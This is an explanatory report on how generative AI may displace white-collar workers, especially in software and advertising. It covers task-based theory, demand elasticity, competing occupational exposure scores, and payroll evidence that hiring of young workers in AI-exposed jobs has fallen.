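# AI and white-collar jobs: which occupations are at risk, and the evidence from software and advertising

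## What displacement means and how it is counted

Generative AI is software that produces text, images and computer code on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI tools have become routine in American offices. In August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Employment held up over the same period, though growth has lately been thin. US employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month in the year to October 2026, then shed 6,000 in November, which left the total essentially unchanged, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Young people in some office jobs are doing worse than these totals suggest. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in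 *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations.

Economists disagree about how much of that gap AI caused. From here on, displacement means a fall in the number of workers employed in a kind of work because AI does part of it. Payroll counts can show a fall, but finding the cause requires a comparison with workers or firms not affected by AI, and good comparisons are scarce.

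### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A job is a bundle of tasks. A copywriter at an advertising agency takes a client's brief, researches the product, drafts several versions, edits one and defends it in a meeting. AI can take over one of these tasks, speed it up, or create a new one, such as checking a hundred machine-written drafts. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out the standard framework, in which workers or capital (machines and software) do each task, and tasks move from workers to capital as AI improves or gets cheaper. It gives customer service inquiries as a current example of such a move, and app developers and drone pilots as examples of work that earlier technology created. New work of this kind can offset the losses, but it is not guaranteed to.

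Much depends on whether the human part of the job can be swapped out for more of the machine part. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, illustrate this with an occupation that turns software (A) and analyst hours (H) into reports (Y):

Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on software, and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. The example starts with 10 units of each input, equal weights and an output of 10 reports, and then the software's efficiency doubles. If the two inputs are poor substitutes (ρ = −1), output rises to about 13.3 reports, because the analyst's hours become the bottleneck. If they are good substitutes (ρ = 0.8), it rises to about 14.8. In the second case the firm depends less on the analyst, so cutting her hours reduces output less.

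The effect of automation on an occupation depends on which tasks are automated as well as how many. Steele and Cruz cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more workers and lowers its pay, while automating its inexpert tasks does the reverse. Two occupations with the same share of automated tasks can therefore see pay and the number of workers move in opposite directions.

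Tasks also depend on one another. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a model by Demirer and colleagues in which production is a sequence of steps. AI carries out runs of consecutive steps, and firms regroup the rest into new jobs. In this model, an occupation is more at risk if its automatable tasks are next to each other than if they alternate with tasks only a person can do, because every handover takes time. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) argues that AI can break up and regroup jobs without fully automating any task, by making it easier to pass context from one task to the next. Direct evidence from real projects is still limited. But regrouping makes jobs harder to count, because an occupation can shrink in the statistics while people with a different job title continue to do much of its work.

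### Layoffs, forgone hiring and relative decline

An employer that needs fewer people can lay some off or not replace those who leave. For example, if a firm with 100 staff loses 15 in a year to resignation and retirement and hires only five, it ends the year with 90 staff without dismissing anyone. The ten jobs it left unfilled are a form of displacement called forgone hiring.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that who bears the loss depends on whether employers freeze hiring or lay people off. A hiring freeze protects existing employees and shuts out applicants, who are mostly young, while layoffs fall on people who have already started work. The two can also be hard to tell apart in the statistics. Employment at the end of a quarter equals employment at the start, plus hires, minus separations (workers leaving, by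 layoff or resignation), plus a small remainder for things like workers ageing from one bracket into the next. Someone who starts and leaves within the same quarter counts as both a hire and a separation, so they don't affect the net change. Meng and Chen show that including or excluding such people changes how much of the same net fall in employment is attributed to hiring and how much to separations.

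Surveys of laid-off workers are a poor measure of forgone hiring because they miss jobs that employers never advertised. Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, reports Gallup data in which only 1% of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the reason. That is decent evidence against mass AI layoffs, although workers may not know why their employer let them go. Human resources executives see AI's impact mostly in merged roles and avoided hiring, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

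Employment can also fall in one group without falling in total, and it can fall relative to another group without falling in absolute terms. Suppose exposed jobs stay at 100 while less exposed jobs grow from 100 to 110. Exposed jobs are then 9% below where they would be had they kept pace, although their number hasn't changed. Meng and Chen found a similar pattern in government survey data to September 2026. The ratio of exposed to other employment had fallen about 12% further among workers aged 22 to 25 than among those aged 30 to 49, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed. The estimate is fragile, shrinking to about 2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally.

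### Why cheaper work can mean more jobs

If AI lets four people do the work of five and customers buy the same amount as before, one of the five is no longer needed. The counterargument is that AI makes the product cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the extra sales may need more workers than the efficiency saved. Steele and Cruz trace this argument to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that using a fuel more efficiently can raise total consumption of it.

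Bessen (2019) puts the argument in a simple form in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. Let L be the number of workers, A the output of each, w the wage, p the price and D(p) the quantity customers buy at that price.

- Output is A × L.
- Under competition, with labour the only cost, the price equals labour cost per unit: p = w/A.
- Firms make what customers buy, so L = D(p)/A.

Demand elasticity, written ε, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If it is constant, purchases are proportional to p^(−ε). Now let each worker become θ times as productive. The price falls to 1/θ of its old level, purchases grow by a factor of θ^ε, and each unit needs only 1/θ as much labour. Employment therefore changes by the factor θ^ε/θ, or

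θ^(ε − 1)

Above an elasticity of one, employment grows. Below one, it shrinks. For a productivity gain of 25% (θ = 1.25) the results are:

| Demand elasticity | Price | Purchases | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −20% | +12% | −11% |
| 1.0 | −20% | +25% | no change |
| 1.5 | −20% | +40% | +12% |

A productivity gain of 25% is realistic for some office tasks. The SIEPR brief cites a 15% gain among call-centre agents who had an AI assistant, and gains of 10 to 30% among software developers, depending on the firm.

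The formula rests on strong assumptions, and relaxing them mostly lowers the employment it predicts. If labour is only half of a firm's costs and its other costs per unit stay the same, a 25% productivity gain cuts the price by 10% instead of 20%. With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases then rise by about 17%, and employment falls by about 6% instead of rising by 12%. The result is the same if labour is the only cost but the firm passes on only half of the saving. If it passes on nothing and sales stay flat, employment falls by 20%. Firms with market power may still cut prices. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) gives the example of a monopolist that wants to keep its markup constant. Bessen's version also holds wages and incomes fixed, and it assumes that technology makes workers more productive, leaving aside cases where it replaces them.

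Elasticity can also change over time. Bessen notes that during the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further price cuts increased sales only a little. The US industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, with imports accounting for part of the later decline. On this view, AI's effect on jobs in software, legal drafting or advertising copy depends largely on how much more of each customers want but cannot afford, which forecasters cannot infer from the technology's capabilities.

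An elasticity above one does not protect employment in every model. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. At an elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's formula predicts employment growth, unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. Reduced hiring accounts for more of the lost jobs (13.0 per run) than layoffs do (8.6). At elasticities of 4 and 8, the rise in unemployment nearly vanishes. The model is stylised and its results are not forecasts, but they suggest that when AI can fill a whole position, demand has to grow much faster to keep people employed.

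### What the data can show

No single source covers all of this, and much of the disagreement over AI and jobs comes from researchers using different sources.

Payroll records come from companies that process wages for other firms. The largest study of young workers uses records from one of these companies, ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The records include enough people to follow 22-year-olds in a single occupation almost in real time, but the firms are not a random sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their ADP sample leans towards large firms and manufacturing, and that it shows a wider gap for young workers than national surveys do.

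The US household survey (the Current Population Survey) is the monthly source of the unemployment rate and is designed to represent the whole population, including people without a job. Its sample is much smaller than ADP's, which limits what researchers can learn about narrow age groups at different levels of AI exposure, according to a Brookings analysis. Even its national totals need careful interpretation. Between November 2025 and November 2026, it shows the number of people in work falling by about 120,000, while the government's separate survey of employers implies a gain of around 800,000 payroll jobs. The household survey counts people and the employer survey counts jobs, so a small national change can appear as a gain in one and a loss in the other.

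Job postings show employers' plans before anyone is hired, so they should reveal forgone hiring earlier than other data. But not every posting leads to a hire, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI itself leads employers to post vacancies they are less serious about filling. Online CVs from professional networking sites list each person's employer and job title, so researchers can compare junior hiring at firms that did and did not adopt AI. However, people write these profiles themselves and update them when they choose, and many workers have none.

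Unemployment benefit claims are published weekly and count people who have lost work. They miss almost all forgone hiring, because a graduate who never got a first job usually can't claim.

Company headcounts tie a number to a named firm and a date, but mergers, outsourcing and sales of divisions also change that number, and companies' explanations for the changes deserve suspicion. Brookings observes that a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. It is just as easy to wrongly credit AI with job growth. Steele and Cruz discuss a study of nearly 22,000 firms in which the heaviest spenders on AI, averaging only $33 per employee a month, increased their headcount by 10.2% over two years. They doubt that so little spending could have caused so much growth. More likely, growing firms buy more software. The best way to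 isolate AI's effect is a natural experiment, in which chance or an unrelated rule decides who adopts AI early, so that early and late adopters can be compared fairly, but few such experiments exist.

### Who does what in advertising

Headcounts are especially hard to interpret in advertising because several kinds of firm share the work, and it can move between them. Advertisers are the companies with something to sell, from car makers to local dentists. They fund the rest of the industry, and many have their own marketing staff. Agencies plan campaigns, make the ads and buy the space or airtime. Most of the big ones belong to agency holding companies such as WPP in London, Publicis in Paris and Omnicom in New York, each of which owns many agencies. Clients have traditionally paid agencies largely for staff time, so a tool that saves hours can also reduce agencies' revenue.

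Ad-technology firms supply the software for trading online ads. The Trade Desk helps advertisers and agencies buy space across many websites and apps, Magnite helps publishers sell it, and DoubleVerify checks whether real people could see the ads. Platforms such as Google and Meta own the places where people see ads, including search results, YouTube and Instagram. They sell that space directly and provide tools that write ads, choose audiences and set bids. A dentist who uses those tools may never hire an agency. When a larger advertiser switches to them, the lost work shows up in an agency's headcount, even though the client's marketing department made the change.

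## Which white-collar jobs score as most exposed to AI

Economists score each occupation's exposure to AI by judging how much of its work AI could do or speed up, or by using chatbot records to measure how much of it people already do with AI. The scores are not forecasts of job loss. Computer programmers, customer service representatives, writers and marketing specialists are each near the top of at least one major ranking, and dishwashers are near the bottom. The order in between depends heavily on the method. Nearly all the researchers start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks, skills and abilities of about 1,000 occupations.

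### Rating tasks

The best-known score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which the journal *Science* published in 2024. They took 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET and asked whether access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs for the task at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Each task gets one of three labels:

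- E0, not exposed: an LLM saves little time or makes the result worse.
- E1, exposed directly: an LLM in a chat window is enough to halve the time.
- E2, exposed with added software: the LLM alone is not enough, but software built around it could halve the time. Image generators fall in this group.

If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, its three scores are:

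α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

The researchers treat α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound. Their main score, β, gives E2 tasks half weight because somebody first has to invest in the extra software. Tasks that O*NET marks as core count twice as much as supplemental ones. Here is the calculation for an invented marketing specialist with seven tasks:

| Task | Type | Label | Weight |
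|---|---|---|---|
| Write several versions of an ad | Core | E1 | 2 |
| Summarise customers' comments | Core | E1 | 2 |
| Report on live campaign results | Core | E2 | 2 |
| Make images for ads | Core | E2 | 2 |
| Present plans to clients in person | Core | E0 | 2 |
| Proofread colleagues' text | Supplemental | E1 | 1 |
| Set up stands at trade fairs | Supplemental | E0 | 1 |

The weights add up to 12, with 5 from E1 tasks and 4 from E2 tasks. So α is 5/12, or 0.42, β is (5 + 2)/12, or 0.58, and ζ is 9/12, or 0.75. The hours she spends on each task don't affect these scores. Quite different jobs can also have the same β. An occupation gets 0.5 if a chatbot alone could speed up half of its tasks and none of the rest, or if all of its tasks could be sped up only with software that nobody has built yet.

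The human ratings came from the researchers and from hired annotators who already knew OpenAI's models well. GPT-4 rated the tasks separately. By the human ratings, α averages 0.14 across occupations, β 0.30 and ζ 0.46. On the β scores, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with more than half exposed. Exposure rises with education. The average β is 0.06 in jobs that need almost no preparation and 0.47 in jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree. Occupations that rely on programming and writing score higher than those that rely on science and critical thinking.

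The ratings are noisy. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on about 66% of them under the β scheme, and GPT-4's own ratings matched only 76% of the time when the prompt was reworded. Ratings varied most for two advertising occupations, search marketing strategists first and graphic designers second.

### Rating abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, skip tasks altogether. They describe each occupation as a mix of 52 human abilities, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness. Survey respondents recruited online judged how closely each ability is related to ten applications of AI, such as translation, image recognition and language modelling. Write x_ij for the relatedness of application i to ability j, and a_i for the weight on that application. The exposure of ability j is then

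A_j = Σ_i a_i x_ij

and the exposure of occupation k is the average over its abilities,

Σ_j A_j L_jk I_jk / Σ_j L_jk I_jk

where L_jk is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and I_jk how important. The original index gave all ten applications a weight of one. For the ChatGPT version, Felten and colleagues set every weight to zero except the one for language modelling.

Telemarketers score as most exposed on the new index, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history. The index was built without anyone judging whether AI can do a particular task. Removing nine of the ten applications barely changed the scores (the two versions have a correlation of 0.979), which suggests that the index mostly separates mental work from physical work. It is therefore a weak guide to differences among office jobs, almost all of which involve reading, listening and explaining.

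### Counting what people do with AI

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. An LLM matched each conversation to O*NET's 332 general work activities, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the chatbot did. If someone asks for help with a faulty computer, for instance, the user is trying to get it working and the chatbot is providing technical support. On each side, the score of occupation i is

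a_i = Σ_j 1[f_j ≥ 0.0005] × c_j × s_j × w_ij

- f_j is the share of chatbot use that involves activity j. The bracket equals 1 if that share is at least 0.05% and 0 if it is smaller.
- c_j is the share of those conversations in which the chatbot completed the user's task, according to an LLM that read them.
- s_j is the share in which the chatbot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.
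- w_ij is the importance of activity j in occupation i.

The final score averages the two sides. For customer service representatives it is 0.41. Activities that are common in Copilot chats make up 72% of their work. The chatbot completed the task in about 90% of those chats, and in 59% it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Graphic designers would have been among the top 3% of occupations if the score had counted only how common their activities were. Copilot was poor at visual design in 2024, and its low completion rates moved them to the middle of the ranking.

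Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes similar data in its Economic Index. For the first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched more than four million Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of use, and Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations. Coding was still the largest category in February 2026, at 35%, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

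Handa and colleagues also sorted conversations by how people worked with the model. They counted use as automating if the person handed over a request and took the result with little further involvement, and as complementary if the person learned from the model or went back and forth with it to improve a piece of work. In the first edition, 43% of use was automating and 57% complementary. Automation is much more common among businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its programming interface (API). In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of those uses as automating, compared with about half on the ordinary chat site.

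*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a paper by two Anthropic researchers, combines Claude usage with the older task ratings in a measure called "observed exposure". A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible for an LLM and people use Claude for it often enough in their work. Fully automated use counts in full, and use in which people work together with Claude counts half. Observed exposure is the average across tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. Suppose the invented marketing specialist spends 30% of her week writing ads, which Claude's users fully automate, and 20% summarising comments, which they do together with Claude, while people use Claude too little for her other tasks to count. Her observed exposure is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, below her β of 0.58.

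The gap between β and observed exposure is wider across whole groups of occupations. In computer and mathematical jobs, 94% of tasks are within reach of an LLM as measured by β, but observed exposure is 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute the gap to limits of the models and to slow adoption, which can result from legal rules, missing software or the need for a person to check the output. For example, Eloundou's raters marked authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do it.

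### Where the main occupations rank

The table compares eight white-collar occupations and two manual ones. The Anthropic percentages are from CBS News's list of the company's top ten. For the two coding jobs, the β column relies on a comparison in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto.

| Occupation | β (share of tasks) | Microsoft score | Anthropic observed exposure |
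|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Top fifth of workforce | Outside top 40 | Outside top 10 |
| Computer programmers | Top fifth of workforce | Outside top 40 | 75% (1st) |
| Customer service representatives | Outside top 5 | 0.41 (7th) | 70% (2nd) |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | Outside top 5 | 0.35 (26th) | 65% (5th) |
| Advertising sales agents | Outside top 5 | 0.35 (22nd) | Outside top 10 |
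| Public relations specialists | 80.6% (4th) | 0.37 (18th) | Outside top 10 |
| Writers and authors | 82.5% (2nd) | 0.45 (3rd) | Outside top 10 |
| Graphic designers | Outside top 5 | Middle of ranking | Outside top 10 |
| Dishwashers | 6% (average for jobs needing little preparation) | 0.02 | 0% |
| Floor sanders | 6% (average for jobs needing little preparation) | 0.00 | Outside top 10 |

An occupation's size matters as much as its exposure rank. Customer service scores high on both usage-based measures and employed about 2.9 million Americans in 2023, compared with 846,000 market research analysts and marketing specialists, 276,000 public relations specialists and only 49,000 writers and authors. If exposure led to job losses, far more of them would be in call centres than in copywriting.

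The gap between the scores of computer programmers and software developers is odd, since both write code for a living. Crane and Soto point out that O*NET's task list for software developers is mostly about designing systems and meeting clients and includes little programming, although developers describe doing plenty of it. An outdated task list would lower developers' score on any measure based on O*NET tasks, which probably explains part of the gap. There are also nearly five times as many developers as programmers, so the headline figure of 75% for programmers covers only a small part of the software workforce.

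Marketing work scores high on Anthropic's measure and moderately high on Microsoft's. The ranking of graphic designers is less certain because it depends on how well AI makes images, which has changed a great deal since researchers collected most of these data.

### How far the measures agree

Crane and Soto compared β with the first Anthropic Economic Index. For each measure, they took the most exposed occupations that together account for about a fifth of US employment. Occupations in both groups hold 10.0% of employment. Another 9.9% is in the top group only by β, and 8.8% only by Claude usage. The overlap would be about 4% if the two measures were unrelated, so they have something in common, but about half of the workers in each top group are not in the other. Coders are the exception, with more than 98% of their employment in both groups.

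Crane and Soto think β may be better at identifying occupations that AI will eventually reach, while usage data may be better at identifying those it has already reached, where any effect on jobs should appear first. They are less convinced by Microsoft's data because Copilot is built into a search engine, and they suspect that many of its conversations are ordinary searches for information.

Tomlinson and colleagues report a fairly strong correlation of 0.73 between their score and the Eloundou ratings across all occupations, weighted by employment. Much of that agreement probably comes from the easy distinction between desk jobs and manual jobs. Eloundou and colleagues and Felten and colleagues both found that exposure rises with wages, but Tomlinson and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.13). This is partly because they weighted occupations by size, which gives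 more influence to large, modestly paid groups such as sales and office support. A 2026 literature review by the AI company Cohere found that exposure scores built by different methods often correlate only weakly, and sometimes negatively.

The same method gives different exposure scores depending on which AI model does the rating. In one study, GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 all rated the same task descriptions. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, according to an article by one of the study's researchers on the economics website IZA World of Labor. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* instead describes that range as the share of tasks affected in the average job, and adds that the models' rankings of occupations barely correlate. Either way, anyone who quotes a single figure for the share of jobs exposed to AI should also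 name the model that did the rating.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tried to even out these differences by combining five measures in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026. Three of the measures rest on judgements of what AI could do, and the other two are Microsoft's and Anthropic's usage measures. BLS ranked every occupation on each measure, took the median rank within each of these two groups, and then used a clustering algorithm to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Combining the measures removes some of the noise from any one of them, but it cannot correct faults that all five share.

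### What the scores miss

These scores are all dated. The raters for *GPTs are GPTs* assumed a model that could read no more than 2,000 words at a time and knew no recent facts. Crane and Soto note that the ratings predate every Claude model and coding tools such as Claude Code. GPT-4 also rated tasks, but its training data ended in September 2021, so it knew little about generative AI. Eloundou and colleagues warned at the time that their ratings would change as models improved. Massenkoff and McCrory accept that the ratings need updating, and their own measure has the same problem because it never counts a task rated infeasible in 2023. So far this has had little effect, as only 3% of observed Claude use falls on such tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues also acknowledge that their 2024 conversations are dated, and refer readers to a follow-up that applies their method to data from early 2026.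 BLS adds that most of its five sources leave out image and video generation, a large omission for advertising.

Chat logs are also a poor record of what people do at work. On the user side of Microsoft's score, fast-food cooks rank higher than 83% of occupations, presumably because people ask chatbots for recipes at home. On the side that measures what the chatbot does, they rank higher than only 6%. Passenger attendants come 12th overall and fashion models 35th, both ahead of software developers. The totals also depend on an arbitrary cut-off for how common an activity must be before it counts. Tomlinson and colleagues show that changing this cut-off can move the share of workers with at least half of their work covered from near 0% to near 100%. They therefore defend only comparisons between occupations, which change little with the cut-off.

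To measure actual work more closely, Anthropic researchers Massenkoff and McCrory leave out non-work conversations and include API traffic. Anthropic's January 2026 report also adjusted for how often Claude succeeds, which changed how exposed some occupations appeared, although data entry keyers and database architects remained highly exposed. Anthropic (2026) has since added a survey asking users how AI is changing their work, because conversations don't capture what happens outside them. These data still cover only one company's customers, and Claude's users do more coding than most.

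Every measure also adds up tasks, abilities or activities as if they were independent. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if this describes most work poorly, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". One reason to doubt the assumption is that AI may take over runs of neighbouring steps, as it does in the model by Demirer and colleagues. Another comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025). In its model, higher average exposure reduces demand for an occupation, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks offsets some of the loss because workers can put more effort into the rest. On that account, a public relations specialist whom AI helps only with press releases is in a better position than a data entry keyer whom it helps a little with everything, even if their average exposure is equal. Massenkoff and McCrory know of these arguments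 but still use the simple average because they expect large effects to appear first where average exposure is highest.

Neither β nor the Felten index measures whether AI will replace workers or help them, which is the question workers care about most. Felten and colleagues give the example of telemarketers, their top-ranked occupation. Software could feed a telemarketer useful replies during a call, or a bot could make the call instead. Tomlinson and colleagues come closer by separating what users want from what the chatbot does. They find that AI is relatively more likely to perform the work itself in media and finance jobs, but warn against reading that as a forecast. Cash machines took over a core task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

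Anthropic's split between automating and complementary use has a similar weakness, because it describes conversations rather than staffing decisions. A copywriter who asks Claude for a first draft and pastes in the result has automated a task, but she still has her job and may take on more clients. A customer service line that answers callers through the API, however, can run without any employee. So the 77% figure for API use is probably more informative about displacement than the 43% figure from the chat site. There is some evidence that Anthropic's distinction matters for jobs. In the November 2025 version of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline among young workers was concentrated in occupations where AI use is mostly automating.

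### Whether scores predict job losses

Earlier attempts to rank vulnerable occupations have a mixed record. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs could move offshore, but most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate ten years later. Chicago Fed researchers compared the automation-risk scores that Frey and Osborne published in 2017 with employment changes in 73 occupations between 2019 and 2024. The scores were right on average, but outcomes varied widely among occupations with the same level of risk, so the scores were much less useful for judging a single occupation than a group of them.

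Generative AI is too recent for a test of that length. Dominski and Lee (2025) re-scored occupations with newer models and found that higher exposure was associated with lower employment. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. Results can also depend on the choice of rater. According to the IZA article, when researchers linked exposure ratings from four AI models to local employment data, the conclusions reversed depending on the model.

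Massenkoff and McCrory also compared observed exposure with BLS employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of additional exposure, projected growth is 0.6 points lower. They treat this as mild support from an independent source, but the projections are not fully independent, because BLS staff used the Felten and Eloundou scores to choose which occupations to examine for AI effects. Still, β alone shows no such relationship with the projections, so observed exposure seems to add some information.

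BLS warns that its exposure categories are not forecasts, and its newer projections support this. TechInformed reports that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" category, but BLS expects employment to fall by 5% in customer service and grow by nearly 4% in web development between 2025 and 2035.

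## The case that AI is closing entry-level jobs

Young office workers face a weak job market, and one explanation is that employers now give AI much of the work they used to give beginners. On this view, employers hire fewer beginners but keep their experienced staff. The main evidence is the study of ADP payrolls that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in August 2025 and revised a year later.

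### The 19% gap

ADP runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only the firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a firm changing its payroll provider would not be mistaken for one laying off all its staff. They counted full-time employees under 70, between 3.5 and 5 million a month. They then ranked occupations by GPT-4's β scores and divided them into exposure quintiles. The quintiles differ a lot in size. In a similar ADP sample of 25,000 firms, the most exposed quintile had 38% of employees in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

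Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. With both groups set to 100 at the start, the figures are:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 100 | 89 |
| Three less exposed quintiles | 100 | 110 |

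Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers in the sample fell about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and rose about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. About half of that gap is jobs that disappeared, and the other half is growth that the exposed occupations missed. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, 57 were in the exposed occupations. By June 2026 those occupations employed about six fewer and the others about four more, so total employment for the age group fell by only 2%.

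Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations grew by about 10%, about as much as in the other quintiles. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. The difference was 5 points for those aged 26 to 30, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and close to zero for workers over 35. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the totals. Employment across all ages rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

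In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. Marketing and sales managers of the same age showed a similar but smaller decline. Losses among young workers were fairly widespread in the occupations most exposed to AI, and their employment rose in about 30% of occupations in the most exposed quintile, compared with about 60% in the least exposed. The study's most useful comparison is with experienced workers in the same occupations, because a slump in demand for what those occupations produce should have hurt them too.

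The size of the fall depends partly on how the researchers handled missing data. ADP has no job title for roughly 30% of the records, and the researchers filled many of these gaps with the occupation the same person had in another month. With this method, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by 12%. When they dropped the incomplete records instead, it fell by 8%. Employment fell either way, but the direction of the change deserves more weight than its exact size.

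### Why the headline went from 13% to 16% to 19%

The first version of the paper, with data to July 2025, reported a 13% relative decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs. The November 2025 version, with data to September, reported 16%. Both figures came from regressions that compared groups of workers within the same firm in the same month. If a bank cut all its staff by a tenth, the cut would not affect this comparison, which measures only whether the bank's young workers in exposed jobs did worse than its young workers in other jobs.

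The 2026 revision leads with the kept-pace gap instead, because it requires no modelling choices. That gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. Comparing 19% with the earlier 13%, which used a different measure, would overstate the change.

The older method now gives weaker results. The estimated decline for the most exposed quintile was 11.7 log points under the sample rules of August 2025 (for changes of this size, a log point is roughly one per cent). Under the same rules, the new data give a decline of 5.3, which is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed quintile held up, at 12.8 compared with 10.5, and looser sample rules give significant declines in both groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues link the instability to improvements in how they process the data. The instability is still a weakness, because the within-firm comparison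 is their best check on whether young people in exposed jobs simply happened to work for firms that were struggling for other reasons.

### Fewer hires, more automating use, steady pay

The loss of young workers came from reduced hiring. The researchers counted someone as a hire if they were on a firm's payroll one month but not the month before, and as a separation if they were on it one month but not the next. They divided the twelve-month total of each by the headcount a year earlier. Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen across age groups and levels of AI exposure. A wave of AI layoffs would have raised the separation rate of young workers in highly exposed jobs, but that rate dropped by no less than it did in jobs with little exposure. The hiring rate for young workers fell more in the most exposed occupations.

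The Dallas Fed reached a similar conclusion from the US household survey. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* traces the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, as many graduates do. Layoffs and a lower chance of finding work among the unemployed mattered less. This helps explain how junior employment can fall sizeably while the unemployment rate barely changes. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues, who found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

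As in the November 2025 version, the decline is steeper in occupations where AI use is mostly automating. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to measure the share of each occupation's AI use that is automating, the share that is complementary, and total use. They estimated how each measure relates to employment growth since November 2022, holding the other two constant. The table shows the difference in growth, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation above average on each measure. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

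| Age | Automating use | Complementary use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −2.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −3.7* |

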